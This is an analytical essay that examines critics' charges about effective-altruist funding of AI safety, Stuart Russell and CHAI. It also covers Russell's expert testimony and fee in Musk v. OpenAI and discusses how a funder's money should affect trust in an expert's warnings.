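Most critics of this money criticize AI safety as a field and say little about Russell or CHAI. They usually start from real grants, but their largest totals add money already spent to money that donors have only set aside or promised. They make four main charges. The record clearly supports the charge that a few donors built the field, and largely supports the charge that Russell's centre depends on warnings. It does not support the charge that Russell is paid to warn. Critics also say that fear of AI helps the industry, but there is little sign that Russell's warnings do.

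### Weiss-Blatt's totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, supplied the figures behind the best-known attack on the field. In December 2023 she estimated that effective altruist donors had given half a billion dollars to groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes hundreds of groups, from university laboratories like CHAI to blogs. She traced much of the money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (the FTX exchange founder convicted of fraud). Moskovitz and Tallinn supplied nearly all of CHAI's known gifts, and Bankman-Fried is not among its known donors.

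Half a billion dollars is plausible. Longterm Wiki, a reference site compiled largely by software, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at more than $336 million, which fits Weiss-Blatt's description of it as by far the largest donor. This is only a rough check because the site's figures are inconsistent. It says these grants are about 12 per cent of the funder's total, but $336 million is about 8 per cent of the $4 billion it lists.

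In a later post, Weiss-Blatt said her data had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and she raised the total to about $1.1 billion. More than half of the new total was therefore the institute's money, largely from a cryptocurrency gift Buterin made in 2021. The institute had not necessarily spent that money.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published an illustrative total of $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion came from Coefficient Giving. The total mixes past grants, transfers between organizations, and projected future commitments.

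Adding up grants can count the same money twice when a recipient passes some of it on. If a donor gives $100 to an institute and the institute gives $40 of it to a university, the two gifts add up to $140, although the donor gave only $100. Some of Russell's funding could be counted twice in this way, because Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme, which gave him about $340,000.

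Past grants cannot plausibly account for all of the $2.034 billion. By November 2025, Coefficient Giving had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and the largest share went to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. AI grants of $2 billion would have been about half of that total. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes passed $1 billion a year only in 2025, and that the organization expected its giving to grow by half in each of the next two years. Much of the $2.034 billion must be money that Coefficient Giving may give in future.

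CHAI's share depends heavily on which total a critic uses. The first column of percentages counts only direct grants to CHAI, and the second adds the money that went through BERI or to publicity for Russell's book. The $500 million and $1.1 billion rows leave out the $600,000 increase in the 2021 grant, which Open Philanthropy didn't list until April 2024.

| Total | What it counts | Direct grants | With BERI and the book |
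|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million | Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk by October 2016 | 74% | 74% |
| $336 million | Its AI safety grants, according to Longterm Wiki | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| $500 million | Weiss-Blatt's total for all donors, December 2023 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| $1.1 billion | The same, with the Future of Life Institute's money | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| $2.034 billion | Coefficient Giving's part of the October 2026 total | 0.9% | 1.0% |
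| $2.879 billion | The whole October 2026 total | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The first total comes from *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. When CHAI opened, its launch grant was about three quarters of everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety. The last two rows understate CHAI's share because they compare its past grants with a total that includes future ones. CHAI probably received about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's past AI safety spending, though a small share of a large funder's money can still be most of one centre's budget.

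Other critics quote much larger sums. The New York Post reported a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's account deceptive. The Post's article says that $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, went to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. The rest probably includes the donors' giving to unrelated causes such as malaria prevention.

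The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI and accused this network of ignoring the risk that America will fall behind. His group is tied to Leading the Future, a political network backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, both of which want lighter regulation. That interest does not make the figures wrong, but they are misleading because readers will take a total for all causes as the total for AI.

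### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to make a political accusation. In October 2025 he and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate them.

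In November Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires. He was criticizing the donors and the groups they fund, and he does not appear to have singled out Russell or CHAI.

Sacks's $1 billion figure comes from Weiss-Blatt, who was counting money to study or reduce the risk, but he called it propaganda money that had bought a global publicity campaign. Of the $20.7 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for CHAI and Russell's book, the only grant made for publicity was the $17,000 for *Human Compatible*, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Most of the rest probably paid for students, researchers and computers.

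Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries differ in politics, media and economic prospects, so the gap cannot show that donations caused Americans' distrust of AI. Data on whether American opinion changed as the spending changed would be more useful.

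Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the billionaires worry about extinction. If he was right, the supposed campaign had mostly failed to spread its message.

The public seems to have moved closer to the donors' concerns in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, quoted polling by David Shor in which 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Shor also found that the issue's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz attributes the growing concern to the Hugging Face attack and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. News events explain such a sudden change better than a decade of research grants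 does.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied to Sacks eight days before the funder became Coefficient Giving. The spokesperson said that technology had greatly improved people's lives and that AI could speed up science and economic growth, but that it also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The spokesperson added that the funder supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. A few days earlier, Klemin (2025), editor of the funder's newsletter, *Open Philanthropy Update*, had pointed readers to two posts by Berger and the funder's president, Emily Oehlsen, on why it funds work both to harness AI's benefits and to reduce its risks.

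The spokesperson answered the suggestion that Open Philanthropy is hostile to technology, but did not dispute the size of the spending or the claim that it was the largest donor, which are the strongest parts of the critics' case.

Sacks has a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, and has long argued for little regulation of technology. Both are reasons to check his claims, but the problems with those claims do not depend on his investments.

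Better evidence supports a narrower claim about the media. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as NBC News, Time and the Guardian. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell's donors include Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, all of which have also funded CHAI or Russell. Someone who reads an alarming article by a Tarbell fellow and then hears Russell give a similar warning could take them for independent sources, when some of the same donors helped pay for both.

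The centre's director, Cillian Crosson, told the Examiner that neither Tarbell nor its donors had any say over the fellows' stories. The Examiner found no example of a donor changing a story, but it found that fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation. NBC disclosed the connection when its fellow covered a dispute involving the Future of Life Institute.

### The Stanford Review and the slowdown campaign

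On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) bases much of the case on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies called on the government in July to slow the development of automated AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

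Wang ties Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism through their jobs, political donations and, in Hedley's case, an online forum account and a conference talk. None of these links involves Russell or CHAI. The nearest connection is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports Encode and also gave CHAI $799,000.

Several of the links are weak. Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. But Hedley took that job in 2024, two years after FTX collapsed, so the gift is poor evidence about him. Adler gave money to a political committee funded mainly by Anthropic, which shows that he shared a cause with the company but not that it paid him. Both men had worked at OpenAI, which could also explain their concern.

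Wang does show that people who already knew each other acted quickly. A congressman introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the letter appeared within a week. This is good evidence of coordination, which is normal in a political campaign, but much weaker evidence that the campaigners did not believe what they said. The people who signed the letter earned their salaries from the companies they wanted to slow down. Russell had called for a pause in March 2023 and a prohibition in October 2025, before any of these events.

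In a post on X on 14 September, the commentator Kevin Bass made a more sweeping version of this criticism (Bass 2026). He claims that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, now held by Good Ventures, grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argues that groups that depend on that money, including METR and Tarbell, therefore need Anthropic to succeed, and that they become louder about AI's dangers as the company grows.

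Bass dates the $500 million figure to early 2025, when the couple moved the shares, but Forbes India gives it as an estimate for mid-November. The $7.7 billion figure is unconfirmed. Bass also says the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, but its assets were about $10 billion in late 2025, so $7.7 billion would be less than half of the new total unless its other investments had shrunk. His description of METR as "on Anthropic's payroll" is not literally true, since METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

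The concern about indirect dependence is reasonable for Coefficient Giving's future grants. It applies to little of the money for CHAI, because Open Philanthropy had awarded about nine tenths of it before Moskovitz bought the shares. The rest, including the $600,000 increase in the 2021 grant, came afterwards.

### Critics who worry about present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's research on AI ethics, criticises the same donors. Sacks thinks they have made people too afraid of AI, while Gebru thinks they have made people afraid of the wrong things. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published in Wired on 30 November 2022, she argued that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. She ended by urging readers to stop thinking about a hypothetical apocalypse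 "imagined by the privileged few". Her example of a better approach was Te Hiku Media, which built language technology for te reo Māori under a licence that gives Māori the first benefit from their data.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a priority. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they argue that the movements share roots in eugenics and use the prospect of very capable AI to promise a utopia. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they needed an acronym because people such as Bostrom belonged to so many of these movements.

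These are criticisms of a movement, and they apply to Russell mainly because of his funders and his intellectual debt to Bostrom. His argument about badly chosen objectives does not depend on claims about utopia or the distant future, so someone who rejects longtermism can still accept it.

Gebru's claim about a race is much stronger for Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which went on to build and sell some of the most powerful AI systems, than for its grants to CHAI. Her objection that such funding draws attention away from present harms is harder to test. If CHAI had not existed, some of its doctoral students might have studied biased software or surveillance instead. But the donors probably would not have given the same money to Gebru's preferred projects, because they were looking for ways to prevent a catastrophe.

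The Tarbell fellows' reporting is also some evidence against the charge. The Washington Examiner found that they had covered deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. Gebru wants people to notice these kinds of harm, and donors worried about extinction helped to pay for the coverage. Russell has also spent years campaigning against autonomous weapons, which do not depend on any future breakthrough.

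Gebru founded a research institute that relies on foundation grants, so she competes with AI safety groups for philanthropists' money and attention. Most people who run nonprofits also compete for funding, and her doing so is irrelevant to whether present harms receive too little of it.

### Is Russell paid to warn?

Some people are paid to warn the public about AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsors popular YouTube creators, and one paid video drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An episode of the science programme *SciShow* sponsored by the group drew 1.8 million. There is no record of any donor paying Russell in this way.

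The $17,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to publicize *Human Compatible* comes closest to supporting the charge. Russell may have earned some royalties as a result, but he had already written the book.

Critics could also cite Russell's fee as an expert witness against OpenAI, whose lawyers called him a "doomer" in a court motion, but that money came from Musk, not Open Philanthropy. The evidence does not support the charge that Open Philanthropy paid him to warn about AI.

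### Does CHAI depend on warnings?

This charge is largely accurate if it means that CHAI relies on money from people who think AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the centre's known income, and most of the other known donors share its concern about AI.

The charge is less convincing if it means that the donors would withdraw their money whenever Russell softened his public statements. No published grant requires him to say anything. Coefficient Giving said in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it had given its early AI safety grantees a lot of flexibility. Most of CHAI's work is technical research, which the centre could continue even if Russell stopped giving interviews.

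The same letter shows that this freedom was limited to exploring different approaches to "mitigating potential worst-case risks". A researcher could therefore reject every existing method of controlling AI and remain a good candidate for funding, but someone who concluded that the risk was negligible would have no reason to apply. CHAI depends much more on the premise that the danger is serious than on any particular conclusion about what to do.

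### Did a few donors build the field?

The record supports this charge more clearly than the others, and the funder has said much the same. Open Philanthropy (2016) launched CHAI partly for that purpose. Coefficient Giving wrote in its letter that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the problem when it started funding this work, so it mostly paid for early research centres and training new people. When Smith asked Berger whether organisations such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, he replied that this infrastructure "clearly would not".

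Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quoted an October 2023 report that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, Georgetown University and other institutions that advise the US government. Naked Capitalism's commentary accused the funder of "laundering" money through the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government offices. That word suggests a crime, but paying a nonprofit to run a fellowship programme is legal and common. The Philadelphia Inquirer later described the wider result as a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

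The most detailed academic account is a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, which Weiss-Blatt quotes at length in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. Gleiberman argues that effective altruists talked to the public about global poverty while their core members cared most about AI and other existential risks. She says that at the centre of the movement, donations go to effective altruists themselves, including privileged students at elite universities.

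Her description partly fits CHAI, since most of the money probably paid for doctoral students and researchers at Berkeley, whatever they thought of the movement. The evidence of a deliberate bait-and-switch is mainly old online forum posts, such as one from 2013 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called the rest of effective altruism useful only for bringing people to "the actual plot". These posts show what some influential members thought, but the views in them don't fit CHAI's main donors well, because Tuna and Moskovitz have given more to global health than to any other cause, and Open Philanthropy announced in 2016 that AI would be a priority.

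The best reply to the charge is that a field's origin does not settle whether its subject matters. Adelstein told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement about a serious risk is no argument against it, and he described the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map as fragmented. Shared donors still weaken arguments that rely on agreement among researchers. If one funder chose ten research groups partly because they took the danger of AI seriously, their agreement that AI is dangerous is much weaker evidence than the agreement of ten groups chosen for other reasons. Russell's opinion predates the funding, so this applies less to him than to the people who trained in the field afterwards.

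### Does fear of AI help the industry?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of extinction helped AI companies avoid strict rules. Its example is a European leader who cited a 2023 statement backed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch compares the executives to tobacco executives, but thinks they more likely noticed a useful story than secretly agreed on a plan.

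The tobacco comparison does not fit well, because tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous. The example also does not show that the warnings weakened the law, since a politician who wanted lighter rules to attract investment could have done the same without mentioning extinction.

Mowshowitz replies that the companies discourage employees from talking publicly about existential risk, and that some of the most worried have resigned in order to speak. If the fear were good marketing, he argues, the companies would not keep their employees quiet. This is a reasonable point, though a company might still prefer its chief executive to control the message, and Mowshowitz has long argued that the danger is real.

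The companies' political spending suggests that they disagree about whether regulation helps them. Before the 2026 primary in New York's 12th congressional district, Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political money, found that a committee backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who campaigned on regulating technology. A committee backed by Anthropic had spent about $3.5 million supporting him. If fear of AI reliably helped the whole industry, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz would have had little reason to oppose him. The charge that a company benefits from this fear is more plausible for Anthropic, which may gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

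It is weak for Russell, because the prohibition on superintelligence that he supports would stop Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

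## What did the court in Musk v. OpenAI make of Russell as a witness?

The judge in *Musk v. OpenAI* found Russell qualified to testify about AI and its risks. She admitted three of his four opinions and excluded the one about catastrophe, because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. She did not base her ruling on who funded his research. The jury later found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show what jurors thought of Russell.

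Musk sued in August 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaking promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Microsoft of helping them. The case gave OpenAI a chance to challenge Russell's standing as a witness under formal rules, before a judge who had to give reasons for any ruling.

### OpenAI's motion

Musk's lawyers hired Russell as their expert on AI. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), he was the only expert they called to address the technology directly. His task was to explain the dangers of AI and the pressure on companies to build it quickly, not to assess OpenAI's corporate documents or internal safety policies.

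OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes the motion, in which OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity", and called his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". The remark about his career hints that he had a personal stake in his warnings, but it is about his lectures, not grants.

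The Midas Project, a nonprofit that criticizes OpenAI, accused the company of a double standard. Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that a race to build AI at the expense of safety was irrelevant to the case, although OpenAI's own charter warns of such a race. The Midas Project was in a dispute with OpenAI, which had subpoenaed its communications during the same lawsuit, but the signatures and the charter are public.

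Altman's signature makes it hard for OpenAI to call the subject itself alarmist. But it does not answer the legal objection, because people can sign the same sentence without having a reliable way to estimate the risk.

### The rule on expert evidence

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw or heard. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert give opinions if the expert is qualified and the opinion is relevant and reliable. The side calling the expert has to convince the judge that the testimony meets these conditions before the jury hears it.

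"Reliable" refers to the expert's method, so a judge can admit an opinion she thinks is wrong if the expert reached it in a sound way. Experts may use other people's findings, but they have to apply their own judgement to them. An engineer, for example, could use a laboratory's measurements of the steel in a bridge to work out why the bridge collapsed. She could not tell the jury that it had a 30 per cent chance of collapsing merely because a colleague had guessed so.

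A second rule, Rule 403, lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfairly swaying the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A financial interest does not by itself disqualify an expert under either rule. The opposing lawyers can raise it in cross-examination, and the jury decides how much it matters.

### The order of 25 March 2026

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on each of Russell's opinions.

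| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | The same | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the safety risks | Also based only on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
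| The risks could become catastrophic if people do not adequately address them | Also speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

The judge found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. Although he offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, she held that his testimony could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also found that the testimony was not unfairly prejudicial, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself.

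The judge found that Russell's experience and his evidence of massive private investment in AI were a sufficient basis for his third opinion. The experience she cited included his policy work and his co-founding of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. A critic could cite the same association as a sign of allegiance to a cause, but that is compatible with expertise. People who know a subject well often campaign about it, and Rule 702 is concerned with their knowledge.

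The judge excluded the fourth opinion because it relied on other people's probabilities that AGI would cause human extinction. OpenAI objected that these came from "unsourced hearsay that he hasn't analyzed himself", and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own. The judge ruled that an expert cannot simply pass on what others have said, and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value.

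Russell had acknowledged this weakness when lawyers questioned him under oath on 2 December 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that he could not tell where the widely cited estimates came from. He gave the example of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 25 per cent estimate of the risk was, as far as Russell knew, only a best guess. Asked whether anyone could reliably put a percentage on the risk, he said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work".

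Russell himself thought people would accept a risk of extinction closer to 1 in 100 million a year, and he said that nothing he had heard from experts or company heads suggested AI was anywhere near that safe. If Acemoglu's 25 per cent covers the next 50 years, then spread evenly it is 0.5 per cent a year, or 500,000 times the risk Russell thought people would accept. Even if Acemoglu overestimated the risk a thousandfold, the actual risk would still be 500 times that level.

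The argument therefore holds even if the estimates are very wrong, but it still needs some reason to think they are not even further off. Russell answers that the companies should have to show their systems are safe, which is a sensible demand for a regulator to make before licensing a product. In court, however, Musk's lawyers had to show that Russell's evidence was reliable.

### What the jury heard

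The two sides disagreed about how much the order had excluded. On 30 April, before the jury came in, OpenAI objected to a slide that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared for Russell's testimony. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the slide referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates of extinction. She replied that Russell could not discuss any catastrophic or extinction event.

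Molo had a point about the judge's written reasons, which concerned unsupported probabilities, because Russell's fourth opinion, as he had summarized it, contained no number. But she had excluded the whole opinion, and she now had a broader reason to keep the subject out, since the trial concerned a charity's promises. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she told him, "I believe that you believe that."

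The judge did not dismiss the danger. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she said "There are risks, sure" and added that a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity.

Russell testified on 4 May. He described risks from AI such as racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that he called making AI systems safe "an unsolved scientific problem". He also said that a handful of companies that reached AGI first could control most of the world's economic activity, and that such stakes might make safety secondary. He did not give the jurors the warning for which he is best known.

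Some reporters doubted that Russell's testimony helped Musk. eWeek noted that a general account of the AI race did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular commitment. The Verge's live coverage, reposted in AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, also questioned the testimony's relevance. These reports criticized Musk's legal strategy more than Russell's honesty.

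In cross-examination, a lawyer told Russell that Musk's company Tesla was trying to develop AGI, and asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he did not know whether Tesla was doing so, but that if it was, "then, yes". The answer was unhelpful to Musk, who was paying him, but it is only modest evidence of independence, because Russell could not plausibly have said that financial incentives affect every AI company except Musk's.

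No question about Open Philanthropy or effective altruism was found in coverage of the cross-examination.

### The verdict

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours after three weeks of testimony and did not rule on the merits. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

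The deadline had come up during Musk's own testimony, when Microsoft's lawyer argued that Musk had three years to sue the company after learning he had a claim. The lawyer showed him a post from September 2020 in which he had written that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. Musk did not sue Microsoft until November 2024. He said Altman had reassured him after the post.

Russell's testimony could not have settled when Musk knew enough to sue, so jurors could have reached this verdict whether or not they believed him.

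### Russell's fee

News reports disagree about Russell's fee. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), gave $5,000 an hour. The Verge's update, as reposted by AIChief, gave $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* gave the $5,000 rate, with the same reduction after 40 hours. It also reported that Russell expected about $235,000 in total, or 20 per cent of his income for the year, and that Musk's family office, Excession, handled the payments.

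The total is compatible with either rate:

- At $5,000, the first 40 hours cost $200,000, and the remaining $35,000 pays for about 23 more hours.
- At $4,000, the first 40 hours cost $160,000, and the remaining $75,000 pays for exactly 50 more hours.

The round number is slight evidence for the lower rate, but Russell may have been estimating. The Associated Press is the stronger source for the hourly figure, but the conflict can't be settled without the trial transcript or his expert report. The total comes only from a secondary source. If it and the percentage are right, he earned almost $1.2 million that year, far more than a professor's salary.

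### A fee and a grant

The $235,000 fee went to Russell himself and came from Musk, who wanted his help in winning damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's grants went to Berkeley, mostly to support other people's research. The fee equals about 1.3 per cent of the $17.7 million in direct grants, but it is much more than any known personal benefit to Russell from Open Philanthropy.

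Musk's money is therefore the bigger problem if the test is personal profit, though the legal system has ways to limit that problem. Federal rules require an expert hired for a trial to disclose the fee, and American legal ethics rules generally forbid making it depend on the result. The other side can also question the expert about the money in front of the jury. The disclosure rules for expert witnesses would not have required Russell to list research grants to his university, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had to raise those themselves.

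Musk's lawyers, like Open Philanthropy, chose someone who already held the opinions they wanted. Musk had also provided most of the money for the programme that gave Russell a research grant in 2015. Russell's witness fee could still have affected what he emphasized or left out on the stand, which is one reason courts allow cross-examination.

The judge also left Musk's own motives to the jury. He had asked her to exclude evidence about his company xAI, including its February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. She mostly refused, writing that his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". She would not let the lawyers turn the case into a trial about xAI, but the jurors could hear that Musk competed with the company he was suing.

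A grant is a weaker personal temptation than a fee, but it can create a dependence that lasts much longer. Russell's work for Musk's lawyers covered one case, while CHAI needed new money each time a large grant ran out.

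## When does a funder's money count against an expert?

A funder's money is a reason to doubt an expert when listeners have to take his word for something and the money could have changed what he says, but not a reason to doubt an argument they can check. Medical trials funded by a company favour that company more often than other trials do. A philanthropist usually has no product to sell, so his money probably has less effect on what any one expert says than on which experts the public hears.

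### Arguments and testimony

Listeners can check an expert's reasons, such as Russell's off-switch result, but most of them have to trust an expert's judgements, such as Russell's view of how likely the safeguards on AI are to fail.

An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of what he said, and logic textbooks usually class it as a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that it is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the only witness to a car crash is the driver's brother. A lawyer who points this out is attacking the witness, but fairly, because the jury has only his word. If the brother had also photographed the crash, and nobody doubted that the photograph was genuine, the family tie would be no reason to ignore it.

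Companies also question their critics because of who funds them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares how tobacco and technology companies fund universities, describes how Google responded to criticism from the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit. Google questioned the group's work because Oracle, a competitor, funded it. Oracle's money was a good reason to check the group's claims, but a poor reason to reject any that readers could verify in public records.

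Most public warnings mix reasons with judgements. Doubts about an expert's funding can fairly lower a listener's trust in the judgements, but they don't weaken the reasons.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), listed five things a layperson can use to judge between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their qualifications, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. Qualifications and track records help very little with the risk of human extinction, because there are highly qualified experts on both sides and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions of this kind. Interests and agreement therefore matter more than they would in, say, a dispute between weather forecasters.

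### How much is a warning worth?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some serious risk is real, and then hears an expert warn about it. The expert would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.3 if it is not, since experts raise some false alarms. Over 1,000 such cases:

- The risk is real in 200, and he warns in 160 of them.
- The risk is not real in 800, and he warns in 240 of them.

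He gives 400 warnings, of which 160 are right, so his warning should raise her estimate from 20 to 40 per cent.

Now suppose money would make him warn with probability 0.6 even when the risk is not real. He still gives 160 correct warnings, but the false ones rise to 480. Only 160 of the 640 warnings are right, so his warning raises her estimate to just 25 per cent. In general, if *p* is her starting estimate, *h* the chance of a warning when the risk is real and *f* the chance of one when it is not, her new estimate is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

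The money has removed three quarters of the warning's effect, but the warning would be worthless only if the expert were as likely to warn about an unreal risk as a real one. The money is also not evidence that the risk is unreal, so someone who hears the paid expert and concludes that the danger must be below 20 per cent has discounted the warning too much.

In this calculation, a grant weakens an expert's warning only if it changes what he would say. If it pays for his students and he would have said the same things without it, his probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.3, and his warning is still worth 40 per cent. To show that the second figure rose, a critic needs evidence of how far funding tends to change what experts say, beyond the fact that the grant exists.

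### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of trials with different sponsors. In 2012, the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, reviewed 48 studies of this question. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.21 to 1.44. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that industry-funded studies were also less likely to find harms.

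Cochrane updated the review in 2017. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and reached the same or similar results.

One possible explanation in the 2012 review was that researchers in sponsored studies drew conclusions their data did not justify. The sponsored trials looked no worse on other measures of quality, such as the usual checks for bias in design. A reader who checked only the methods could therefore miss the funding effect.

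Companies may also pay mostly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case more of their trials would succeed without any distortion. The 1.32 figure combines any such selection with any influence from funding, so it probably overstates how far money changed individual scientists' conclusions.

Some studies have not found this effect. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found a link between industry sponsorship and positive results and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre, found no significant association between the funder and the overall conclusion. But only 11 of those trials had clearly non-industry funding. Seven of the 11 (64 per cent) were positive, compared with 32 of the 40 industry trials (80 per cent). The ratio is about 1.26, close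 to Cochrane's, and the sample was too small to distinguish a real difference of that size from chance.

Among trials with company money, the amount of company involvement seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent). The trials with mixed funding may have tested riskier ideas, so this does not prove that the other funders reduced the company's influence on the results.

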